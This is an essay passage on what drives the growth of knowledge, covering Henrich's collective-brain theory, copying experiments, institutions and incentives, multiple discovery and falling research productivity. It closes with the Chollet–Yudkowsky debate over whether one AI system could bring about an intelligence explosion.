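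Intelligence could still affect the pace in Henrich's model. He assumes that mental abilities are the same in all human populations, which is reasonable for comparing Tasmania with Australia. But he also says that α and β depend partly on how people think. A quicker learner might lose less in copying, so the same formula that explains history with minds held constant suggests that better minds would speed up the growth of knowledge. Skill does affect copying. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reports a copying error of about 8 per cent for experts and 15 per cent for novices in an experiment on making clay figurines.

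Perfect copying, on the other hand, would make both α and β zero. A population of perfect copiers (identical copies of an AI model might come close) would lose no knowledge, but it would also discover nothing unless some of them experimented.

Other models differ on how much a larger population helps. In one by the psychologist Alex Mesoudi, complex skills take longer to learn, so progress levels off. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite his example of mathematics, where students seldom learn anything developed after 1900 unless they do a doctorate. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, by contrast, separate populations combine their inventions, and small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of cultural traits. It is much easier to support the prediction that a larger population helps than a prediction of how much it helps.

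### Tasmania and other toolkits

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected both the model's assumptions and its account of the archaeological record. Leiden University (2016), which took part in the research, summarised their finding on Tasmania as "at odds with the predictions" of the population models. A later review of the archaeology points out that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make stone tools, clothes and canoes, which are more complex. Some archaeologists also doubt that the Tasmanians ever gave up fishing, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

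Others have argued that the Tasmanians dropped tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich answers by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which has a similar but harsher climate. Like the Tasmanians, people there hunted seals and birds, but they also fished and used nets, bows and bone-tipped arrows. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that such tools are useless on cold, wet islands, but it covers only two places.

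Vaesen and colleagues also objected that the model has every learner find and copy the best person. If people learned only from their parents, or only copied the majority, a larger population would bring no advantage. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is multiplied by *p*. Skill then grows or declines more slowly, but the break-even population stays the same unless *p* is zero.

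They also cite evidence that *p* is not zero, and the critics seem to be wrong on this point. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, say they learned most skills from their parents. But boys and young men learn hunting from great elephant hunters, and the Aka recently adopted the crossbow, which their parents could not have taught them.

A subtler problem arises with technologies whose parts affect one another, because a small copying mistake in one part can spoil the rest. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes simulated such technologies in populations of 10 and 500. When parts interacted little and copying was accurate, the larger population did better. As interaction or copying error increased, its advantage became unreliable, partly because learners had trouble picking out good performers. Henrich and colleagues point out that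 the advantage returned when learners could always identify the best performer. So a larger population helps most when people can tell who is good, which journals and examinations help them do in science.

Comparisons of many societies have given mixed results. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Boyd studied the fishing tools of ten groups in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool. Islands with more contact with others also tended to have more kinds of tool and more complex ones. But Mark Collard and his colleagues found no effect of population on tools among 20 hunter-gatherer groups around the world, where the risk of food running out was a better predictor.

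Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, then studied 40 groups of farmers and herders. They counted each group's food-getting tools and the distinct parts in them, and compared the counts with population, rainfall and temperature. This time population did matter. On its own it accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of parts, and it remained significant after they allowed for climate. Collard deserves credit for publishing this, since he joined others in attacking the theory three years later.

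Defenders of the theory blame the hunter-gatherer result on the population figures, which were simple head counts. The model depends on how many people learn from one another, and hunter-gatherers often learn from neighbouring groups. Collard and colleagues reply that they used the same sort of head count for farmers and found an effect anyway. This doesn't fully answer the defenders, because a head count could be a decent measure for farmers and a poor one for foragers. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a later tally by Collard, in which more than two-thirds of the tests had failed to support the population hypothesis. If defenders can always explain a failure by saying that the real learning population was some other size, researchers need to measure contact between groups in advance.

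The successful comparisons have a different weakness. Better farming tools produce more food, which supports more people, so a larger population could just as easily be the result of better tools as the cause.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, describe a study of United States patents and censuses from 1880 to 1940, in which more populous counties produced more patents per person. The link was stronger in counties with a greater diversity of surnames, which the researchers used as a rough measure of diversity in background and occupation. People with the same surname also produced more patents if they lived in a more diverse county. Inventive people may move to large, diverse places, so the researchers also looked at immigration that followed accidents such as famines abroad and the route of a new railway. But counties on a new railway presumably gained businesses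 and investors too, so it is still hard to separate the effect of the collective brain from the other advantages of a busy town.

### Experiments with nets, knots and paper planes

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the size of the group and know who learns from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Players could see others' scores and choose one design to look at. Larger groups produced better designs, and smaller groups were more likely to lose what they had started with.

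Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) ran experiments on image editing and knot tying in which each generation of participants learned from either one or five people in the generation before. In the image-editing task, those with five mostly learned from the best of them but also took useful techniques from the next best, and their skill built up over the generations. The knot-tying experiment began with experts so that the researchers could observe skill declining. It declined faster, and to a lower level, among those with only one person to learn from, which matches the Tasmanian prediction on a small scale.

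In both experiments people could easily find the best performer and ignore the rest. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, removed that advantage. They had 543 Australian undergraduates make paper planes and measured how far the planes flew. Some students worked alone and made eight planes in a row. The others formed chains of eight generations, in which each student made one plane after seeing one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Everyone had to look at all the planes available to them, spending the same average time on each.

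Between the first and eighth generations, average flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in the chains with one model and by 1.38 metres among students working alone. It rose by 0.22 metres with two models and fell by 0.23 metres with four, but neither change was statistically reliable. Yet the larger groups had a wider range of planes to learn from, and their best early planes flew further.

The researchers photographed the planes and had judges rate how closely each resembled the planes its maker had seen. Students in every condition tended to copy the planes that flew further, but those who saw more planes copied less accurately. In Henrich's terms, increasing *N* also increased α. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to hold in mind at once.

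Henrich and colleagues had already answered an earlier paper-plane experiment, which also found no benefit from size, by saying the task was too easy. In the theory, numbers matter only for skills that people can't readily work out alone. The 2019 results fit that answer fairly well, because students working alone did as well as the best chains. But the answer would be more convincing if someone had measured the task's difficulty before seeing the result. In 2004, Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate α and β by having people learn to make real tools. Such estimates would make the theory much easier to test.

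### What the inventor adds

Evolution needs new variants as well as a way to pass them on. In *Not by transmission alone*, Perry, Carter and colleagues (2021) complain that research on cultural evolution has concentrated on how ideas are passed on and neglected where they come from, including the inventor's thinking. They mainly discuss other animals, but the complaint applies to people too. In Henrich's model, a lucky slip and a brilliant insight both count as part of the spread β.

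Boyd and colleagues have themselves shown that copying alone doesn't make a population better off. Suppose most members of a species learn for themselves, which takes effort, and a few simply copy. The copiers get the same knowledge with less effort, so copying spreads. Eventually many of them are copying other copiers, and when the surroundings change, their information is out of date. Copying keeps spreading until copiers do no better than those who learn for themselves, and by then the population is no better off than it would have been without copying. Culture makes the population better off only if people copy selectively, for example by learning alone when that is easy and from others when it isn't, or if they can improve on what they copied.

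The theorists accept that individuals invent. But Henrich argues that after a few generations, people have already made the improvements an ordinary person could think of. The remaining improvements are hard to find, so only a few people find any, and the population advances because others copy them. Muthukrishna and Henrich add that those few need exposure to the right ideas. For example, Einstein examined patents for synchronising clocks before he wrote about time. They also argue that cumulative culture is more likely to start among animals that were already good at learning alone.

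This is a reasonable reply to the charge that they ignore invention, but it doesn't show that inventors' ability is unimportant. If only a few people can find the next improvement, then more such people, or people better at it, might speed up progress a great deal.

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, ran an experiment that varied whether players worked in groups and whether they could reason. Three hundred students had 45 minutes to build a virtual totem pole. They started with six materials and could put up to four items at a time into a workshop, which allowed 209 combinations at the outset. Successful combinations gave them new items, which they could combine again. They needed at least eight innovations to make even a simple log for the totem. Some students worked alone, and others worked in groups whose members could look up one another's discoveries.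 Software bots, alone or in groups, played the same game by combining items at random.

| Players | Built a totem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One bot | 0% | 51 |
| Six bots sharing discoveries | 0.004% | 99 |
| One person | 18% | 181 |
| Six people who saw each other's items but not the recipes | 65% | 654 |
| Three people sharing items and recipes | 70% | 774 |
| Three pairs with partial contact between them | 100% | 1,275 |
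| Six people sharing items and recipes | 87% | 1,461 |

Groups did far better than individuals, and groups of six did better than groups of three. The best of the 60 people who worked alone scored 1,250, and 70 per cent of those in fully connected groups of six scored at least that much. Hiding the recipes cut the average score of a group of six by more than half. A group of six has six times as many working minutes as one person, but Derex and colleagues argue that giving one person the extra time wouldn't be a fair comparison either, because people tire, while members of a group waste time solving the same problem twice. In their own version of the game, with 570 people, scores again rose with group size.

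The evidence on connection is weaker. All the players in the partly connected groups built a totem, against 87 per cent in the fully connected ones, and Derex and Boyd suggest that separate pairs explored more possibilities before they shared them. But the partly connected groups had a slightly lower average score, though not significantly. Derex and Boyd published further evidence for partial connection in 2016, and it makes sense that people who see everyone else's work too early will all follow the same path.

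Henrich and Muthukrishna blame this effect for the decline of the electric car, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 and almost vanished after Ford's Model T appeared in 1908. The example is doubtful because the Model T was cheaper and had a longer range, and it isn't obvious that less contact between engineers would have produced a good battery. Henrich and Muthukrishna also think that large societies are far from being too connected, so the danger is mainly for small teams.

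The experiment's most interesting result for the dispute between minds and culture is that one person working alone scored nearly twice as much as six bots sharing everything they found. People have hunches about which things go together, and the lone players' hunches improved during the game, although only 2 per cent of their combinations worked. Derex and Boyd admit that the bots might compare better with people at a harder task, because common sense about axes and trees helps in making totem poles but might be less useful in designing a kayak.

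On average, five of the six players found at least one thing that was new to their group, so the groups did not depend on a single clever member. Sharing roughly doubled the bots' scores but multiplied the humans' scores by eight. Reasoning multiplied scores by about three and a half for players working alone and by about fifteen for those in groups. When two factors multiply each other like this, asking how much of the totem pole came from intelligence rather than culture makes no more sense than asking how much of Lewontin's wall came from the man who mixed the mortar.

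## The case that universities, firms and governments set the pace

In Derex and Boyd's totem-pole game, the software let group members look up one another's discoveries. Real researchers often have reasons to keep their findings to themselves, and they need an income while they search. Greenland hunters could spread a kayak keel by copying one another, with nobody in charge, but a particle accelerator needs someone to raise money, hire engineers and decide who uses it. People who think institutions set the pace argue that knowledge grows faster where formal rules and organizations are good at getting researchers to share findings, supporting them and organizing large projects.

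### Why researchers give findings away

Around 1728 the Englishman Chester Moore Hall worked out how to combine two lenses so that a telescope showed very little false colour, which Isaac Newton had said was impossible. Hall kept the method secret while he worked on a telescope. Thirty years later John Dollond, who had heard of the method indirectly, patented the lens. Simonton (2018) tells this story in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* to show that two inventions credited as independent may not have been. The story also shows how long useful knowledge can stay hidden when the finder sees more to gain from secrecy.

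The sociologist Robert Merton thought science deals with this problem by rewarding scientists with recognition. Scientists who publish a finding give up control over who uses it. In return, other scientists credit whoever published first, which gives them a reason to publish quickly. Merton called the rule that findings belong to everyone "communism". *The reward system of science* lists it as one of four norms, along with universalism, disinterestedness and organized scepticism.

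Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, discussed James Watson's account of the race to find the structure of DNA. Watson and Francis Crick worked at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and knew that a rival at Caltech, Linus Pauling, might find it first. Watson openly wanted a Nobel Prize, and he pressed other researchers for data that they were sometimes reluctant to share. He and Crick published their model in 1953, and any biologist could then use it. The competition for credit made people guard their data during the race and then publish as soon as they could.

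Losing such a race harms scientists less than they tend to think. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy describes a study of structural biology in which the losing teams usually still published and received only about 20 per cent fewer citations than the winners. Journals sometimes print rival papers side by side so that both teams get credit. According to INSEAD Knowledge, technological invention has no such arrangement.

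### Rival states and safe investments

Scholars gain little from credit if a church or a king can silence them. Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, traces the steep rise in incomes after 1800 partly to the way Europeans exchanged ideas across borders. Europe had many competing states but one community of scholars, the "Republic of Letters", whose members wrote to one another and read one another's books wherever they lived. According to Times Higher Education's review of Mokyr's 2016 book, *A Culture of Growth*, thinkers in trouble at home could find refuge in another country, and courts competed to host the most famous of them. Scholars therefore needed a reputation abroad, which gave them a reason to publish.

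Mokyr counts the Republic of Letters as an institution because it had rules of conduct, above all that anyone could challenge any belief. His example in a VoxEU column is William Harvey, the English physician who argued in 1628 that blood circulates around the body. Harvey had his book printed in Frankfurt, and no single faculty of medicine could stop the rest of Europe from checking his claim. Fifty years later, the physician Thomas Browne recalled that "all the schools of Europe murmured" and condemned the idea, but that eminent physicians eventually confirmed it.

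Mokyr contrasts Europe with imperial China, which had a shared written language but no comparable rivalry between states, and with India, which had the rivalry but less intellectual unity. His argument rests on a few very large cases that differed in many other ways. Europe was also politically divided for centuries before 1800 without getting much richer, so political division alone can't have been enough to make it rich.

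The economic historian Douglass North stressed rules that protect investment. People put money into slow and uncertain projects only if they expect to keep some of the return. In *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), he argued that technology advanced slowly for most of history largely because inventors had no secure property rights in their inventions.

James Watt's steam engine is a good example. In 1769 Watt patented his separate condenser, which greatly reduced the coal an engine burned. Turning it into a product took years of expensive work, and his first backer went bankrupt. The manufacturer Matthew Boulton then took over, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. The partners had commercial engines running in 1776. But they also used the patent against rivals such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had built an engine with two cylinders. It is hard to say whether a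 shorter patent would have sped up or slowed the overall progress of steam power.

### Research that no firm can sell

Even with patents, a firm can keep only part of what its research is worth. Suppose a project costs £10 million and its results will eventually be worth £200 million to everyone who uses them, but the firm can earn only £4 million before others can use the results without paying. The firm would lose money on the project, although society would gain. Governments, charities and universities can fund such projects because they don't have to recover the cost through sales.

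In the 1960s the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid the microbiologist Thomas Brock to study life in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. Brock and his student Hudson Freeze described a bacterium from the springs in 1969 and put samples in a public collection. In the 1980s the biotechnology company Cetus used a heat-resistant enzyme from that bacterium to make the polymerase chain reaction practical. Laboratories now use this method of copying DNA in medicine, forensics and most of biology. No company in the 1960s had a reason to pay for this research, because nobody could have foreseen that it would lead to a commercially useful enzyme.

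The bacterium example was chosen because it succeeded, and plenty of grants led nowhere. It is still good evidence that some knowledge would have come much later without public money. But one example isn't enough to tell whether *more* public money would speed up knowledge growth now, because that depends on what is limiting it.

### More to learn, and larger teams

Another reason research depends more and more on organization, according to the economist Benjamin Jones, is that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He called this the burden of knowledge. A researcher who starts at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 productive years, but loses an eighth of them if reaching the frontier takes until 30.

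People can shorten their training by learning a narrower subject, but then each person can solve fewer problems alone. Specialists have to work in teams, and somebody has to bring them together, pay them and decide who does what. Benjamin Jones reported in 2009 that inventors had become older by the time of their first patent and that research teams had grown (cited in Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*).

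Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi measured the growth of teams in a 2007 paper covering 19.9 million research articles and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. In the social sciences, teams wrote 17.5 per cent of papers in 1955 and 51.5 per cent in 2000. Papers by teams also received more citations than papers by individuals, and this advantage grew over time. Some of the growth in team size may reflect changing habits about who counts as an author, and some of the citation advantage may arise because a team has more people to cite and promote its paper. But changing habits alone seem unlikely to explain a trend across nearly every field.

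The burden of knowledge is usually an argument for institutions, but it comes from a limit on individual minds. People learn slowly, forget, and die, and every newborn starts from nothing. Universities and teams help people cope with these limits. A mind that could absorb several fields in a week would need them much less, at least for this purpose.

### When several people find the same thing

The best-known argument against the importance of individuals is multiple discovery. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases. If Darwin had drowned on the voyage of the *Beagle*, the world would presumably have got the theory of natural selection from Wallace. The same reasoning applies to Newton and Leibniz on calculus, and to Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose telephone documents reached the US Patent Office on the same day. Whitty (2014) collects mathematical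 examples, including a founding theorem of complexity theory that researchers on both sides of the Atlantic proved at about the same time.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, states the general hypothesis that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He noted that people had repeatedly discovered this hypothesis independently for over a century. In 1961 he had gone further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery usually has only one finder because that person published before others could reach the same result.

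If Merton is right, accumulated knowledge and the institutions that direct attention to problems determine what people discover and roughly when. Ability could still matter. Either Newton or Leibniz could have invented calculus without the other, but both were extraordinary mathematicians, and without people of their ability Europe might have waited a long time for it. Merton himself thought that a genius was someone who made many discoveries that would otherwise have taken several lesser scientists.

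Even a discovery that was bound to come eventually can come twenty years earlier because one person was unusually good, and the pace of knowledge growth depends on such differences in timing.

### What chance alone would produce

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton also challenged the argument, by asking how many multiples (independent discoveries of the same thing) there would be if discovery were largely a matter of luck.

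Suppose 1,000 ideas are ready for someone to find, and each of 1,000 researchers has one chance in a thousand of finding any given idea. On average each idea gets one discovery, but luck spreads the discoveries unevenly. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of unlikely independent events, gives the chance that an idea gets exactly *k* discoveries when the average is μ:

P(*k*) = *e*^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!

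With μ = 1, the chance that an idea has no finder is *e*^(−1), or about 37 per cent, and the chance that it has exactly one is the same. About 26 per cent of ideas have two or more finders. The table compares this with a world in which discovery is almost certain.

| Out of 1,000 ideas | Average of 1 discovery per idea | Average of 4.6 discoveries per idea |
|---|---|---|
| Never found | 368 | 10 |
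| Found once | 368 | 46 |
| Found twice or more | 264 | 944 |

In the first world, more than a third of the ideas would go unfound, yet a historian could still compile a list of 264 multiples, longer than Ogburn and Thomas's, and conclude that discoveries are inevitable. In the second world, where 99 per cent of ideas are found, discoveries with a single finder would be rare. Simonton says real records look more like the first world, because single discoveries outnumber all multiples combined, and multiples with two finders are by far the most common kind.

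In a 1978 paper, Simonton found that a Poisson model predicted almost all the variation in the number of people who made each discovery in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. A year later he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and chance again fitted best, followed by the spirit of the times. Simonton writes in *Select Publication Abstracts* that luck plays such a large part that the "great genius" theory is no more tenable than social determinism. His 2018 chapter, which calls the individual genius "critical", is harder to reconcile with that conclusion.

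He also doubts that many of the famous cases are really multiples. Newton's calculus was very different from Leibniz's, and so much clumsier that he thinks it held back English mathematics for more than a century. In one study, the discoveries came within a year of each other in only a fifth of multiples, and were a decade or more apart in more than a third.

Merton's side has a good answer to the Poisson argument. Once a finding is in print, most other people stop looking for it, so the discoveries they would have made are never counted. Suppose an idea has a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody new will find it, and that news of a discovery takes a year to spread. Nine in ten such ideas would be recorded as single discoveries. But if the first finder had never lived, the chance of somebody else finding the idea within twenty years would be 88 per cent. *Busses come in threes, why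 do proofs come in twos?* (2011) points out that the Poisson model also assumes a theorem does not become easier to prove over time, whereas Merton's central claim is that accumulated knowledge makes discoveries easier.

The dispute depends on the yearly chance that someone else will find the same idea, and Clancy has gathered estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance over a whole project was roughly 2.5 per cent. A study of structural biology from 1999 to 2017 found that 2.9 per cent of proteins had been worked out independently by more than one team. If the yearly chance is 2 to 3 per cent, an idea that its finder abandons has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of going unfound for the next twenty years, so its rediscovery in that time is far from inevitable.

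Important ideas are much more likely to be found more than once, because more people look for them. The most heavily studied group of proteins in the structural biology data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 involved more than one plausible effort or workable description. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Potter often had to judge what counted as independent, and his list leaves out anything nobody invented. Still, the gap between 38 per cent and 2 or 3 per cent is large enough that it would remain even if his figures contained a lot of error.

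Clancy concludes that major advances in knowledge would happen without any particular person, though minor ones might not, and this seems right. Losing one person would usually only delay progress on the biggest and most visible problems. The length of that delay has to be estimated from studies of what happened when scientists died or emigrated.

### More researchers for the same growth

If institutions set the pace and rich countries keep expanding them, knowledge ought to grow faster and faster. It hasn't, at least by the measures economists use. Bloom and colleagues start from a simple identity:

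economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) was somewhat lower at the end of the period. The paper measures research productivity as productivity growth divided by research effort. By this measure, it fell by a factor of 41, halving about every fourteen years.

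Computer chips are the clearest case of falling research productivity in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but they estimate that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year in work to raise crop yields, and at a similar rate in work to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied.

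The national figures are rough because the measure of research effort includes spending on music, books and films, and productivity growth can change for reasons unrelated to new ideas. The studies of chips and crops avoid most of these problems, so they are stronger evidence.

A bigger objection, made in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, is that it is odd to count a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas, as Bloom and colleagues do. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as it was, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Needing some 25 times as many researchers for that hardly looks like failure. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point when they say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", though the answer to that question would still be yes.

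The most common explanation for falling research productivity is the fishing-out effect. People found the easy ideas first, and the rest take longer to reach because of the burden of knowledge, meaning that researchers have more to learn before they can add anything new. The other explanation is that institutions have got worse. Perhaps universities now reward safe papers, or dominant companies have less need to innovate, as the Nobel Prize background suggests. Bloom and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations, because they measure growth relative to the number of researchers, which would fall in either case.

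The size of the decline favours the first explanation. If institutions accounted for all of it, research organizations would have to be 41 times less effective than they were in the 1930s, which is very hard to believe. The decline also appears in chip making, seed breeding and medicine, which have different employers and funders. Institutional decay could still explain part of it, and even a modest part would matter. If worse institutions had halved output per researcher, undoing the damage would double the pace.

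Someone who thinks individual ability is the binding constraint could instead argue that a profession that grows 23-fold may run out of exceptional recruits, so the average newcomer adds less. Bloom and colleagues partly account for this by dividing research spending by the pay of graduates, which gives higher-paid researchers more weight, but pay is a poor guide to who will have the next important idea.

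### How institutions hold discovery back

Critics of today's institutions object to the way institutions choose what to support. A grant committee compares proposals before anyone knows the results, so it tends to favour applicants with a good record and projects that fit what its members already believe. Applicants know this and write proposals to suit. The biochemist Katalin Karikó spent years trying to turn messenger RNA into medicine and repeatedly failed to win grants. The University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. Her later work with Drew Weissman made the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 possible, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 2023.

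One striking case can't show that committees choose badly on the whole, since nobody keeps a list of rejected proposals that would have failed. A 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso is more informative because it compares funding rules. It looked at biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that backs people instead of particular projects and tolerates early failure. These biologists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on standard government grants, and they were more likely to move into new topics. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because the charity may have spotted promise that the researchers' records did not show. Even so, the study is some of the better evidence that changing an institution's rules can get more out of similar scientists.

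Reinhardt (2025), in *Unbundling the University*, blames the concentration of research and other roles in universities more than he blames committees. He argues that universities have gained a near-monopoly on "pre-commercial" research, which is work on useful technologies without a clear business case yet. They also train students, award credentials and give expert advice, and these roles conflict with one another. He wants new organizations that specialise in a few of these roles and operate alongside existing universities. Reinhardt runs such an organization, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he also has first-hand experience of trying to do this research outside a university.

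Conformity may do the most harm where multiple discovery is least likely. When everyone can see that a problem is important, many teams work on it, so one committee's mistake does little harm. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people pursue them, so if the one person working on such an idea loses funding, it may be a very long time before anyone else finds it. Potter is less worried, because his list includes inventions and findings whose value was recognised only later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiple discovery was still high. But he calls this weak evidence, since he did not count those cases separately from the rest, and an idea that everyone missed could not be on his list.

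## Whether one AI system or project could outpace the rest of the world

If most major discoveries would have happened without any particular person, AI might also advance without any particular machine or company getting far ahead. François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in 2017 that civilization as a whole improves intelligence and that no single AI could set off an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that one project could not innovate faster than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky has replied to both.

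### Chollet on minds and their settings

Chollet's essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, begins by claiming that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems. An octopus's brain is specialized for living as an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop normal human abilities. Chollet concludes that nobody can make an agent ever more intelligent by improving its brain alone, because its body and surroundings would have to improve too. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he again objected that the idea of an explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence.

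Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in MIRI's reply. The theorem, he points out, gives equal weight to every possible world, including all those in which the past is no guide to the future. The real world has regularities, and some methods pick up more of them than others. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule is:

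probability of heads next = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

If a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts a 73 per cent chance of heads is right from the start. Someone who uses Laplace's rule starts at 50 per cent and, after 73 heads in 100 flips, predicts 74/102, or about 72.5 per cent. But if another coin gives only 7 heads in 100 flips, the rule predicts about 8 per cent, while the first person still predicts 73. The rule is more general because it adapts to different coins. A human is more general still, because a human would also notice if a coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. In the same sense, people are more general than octopuses, and can work on the Moon although they did not evolve to do so.

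The coin also illustrates Yudkowsky's second point, that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot of it. A machine might learn to control an octopus's body in three days, about as long as AlphaGo Zero took to overtake human Go players. The children's fate does not show how much a designed mind would need from its surroundings. Human babies have always grown up around people, so natural selection did not favor brains that could develop without them.

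Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, which would otherwise also prove that humans can't be more capable than chimpanzees. But coin flips are quick, while learning how a drug affects patients after ten years takes ten years, even if a million patients start on the same day. So his reply shows that the need for experience might be a small obstacle, but how small depends on the field.

### What clever people show about machines

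Chollet's next premise is that exceptional intelligence does not bring proportionally exceptional power. If it did, he argues, people with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agrees that intelligence alone has seldom made people influential. He mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs.

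Although one could reply by naming people such as Newton, Einstein and von Neumann, Yudkowsky's main reply is that humans vary too little to tell us much about machines. Nobody has a brain 100 times the normal size or 10,000 times as fast, or a complicated mental faculty that everyone else lacks. If such a faculty needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly ever favour the combination. Complicated faculties therefore have to be nearly universal, and Einstein's brain was a slightly better version of the usual one. Similarly, even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that no primate could reach the Moon.

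If human minds vary too little to show that a vastly larger mind would achieve little, that variation can't show that it would achieve a lot either. To argue that it would, Yudkowsky has to return to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which may be due as much to the start of culture as to better brains.

Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* argues that civilization moves as fast as its fastest member, because one person who gets further than the rest opens the way for everyone. Its example is Einstein, who worked in a patent office while many other physicists had university posts, colleagues and more time to think. Crivello infers that those physicists can't have been held back by their circumstances. But other capable people were working on the same problems as Einstein, and to judge the argument we would need to know how long they would have taken without him.

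### Who designs AI?

Chollet writes that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He says civilization will do it, with books, computers, mathematics and the work of countless people. He compares one researcher's thinking to a single transistor on a chip. He argues that a superhuman AI would also be only one contributor, so it couldn't design its successor alone either.

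Yudkowsky argues that Chollet's conclusion follows only if no single agent can get much further on a problem than human civilization has after working hard on it. That general rule is false, because IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 after people had worked on chess for centuries. Chollet would have to explain why the rule still holds for designing AI.

Chollet could reasonably explain that a chess program can examine millions of positions in a second and the rules determine when it has won, while an AI designer has to train a new model and then find out whether it is any better. Deep Blue also did not build itself. A more serious problem for Chollet is that he compares an AI with one person living one life. Crivello points out that nobody would run only one copy of such a system, and that its owners could switch on a million more, which is impossible with a brilliant human.

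Yudkowsky doesn't think it matters whether one calls the result a single agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently. But if a million copies divided up their work and checked one another's results, Chollet could fairly call them a civilization.

### Bottlenecks

Chollet's last premise is that when one part of a system starts improving itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Self-improving systems therefore tend to progress at a steady rate or level off. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

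Vinding uses the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which designs chips with computers that contain its own chips. Faster chips allow better simulations and design software, which help Intel's engineers make even faster chips. By Chollet's description, Intel is a self-improving system, and a highly intelligent one if we count its staff and computers together. But Naam reported in 2010 that Intel's percentage growth had slowed as the company got larger.

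Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world output refutes the claim about straight lines. An economy of size 100 that adds 2 units every year reaches 500 after 200 years. If it grows by 2 per cent a year instead, it reaches about 5,200. The modern world economy looks much more like the second case. He adds that people look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world did not run out of wheat in 1200. Barak also disagrees with Chollet here. He thinks science has been speeding up because it produces tools for more science. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers, and computer simulations now help physicists.

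Chollet is therefore wrong that progress is linear. But growth of 2 per cent a year is not an explosion, and someone who dropped the linear claim could still hold that bottlenecks will keep AI progress close to its present percentage rate.

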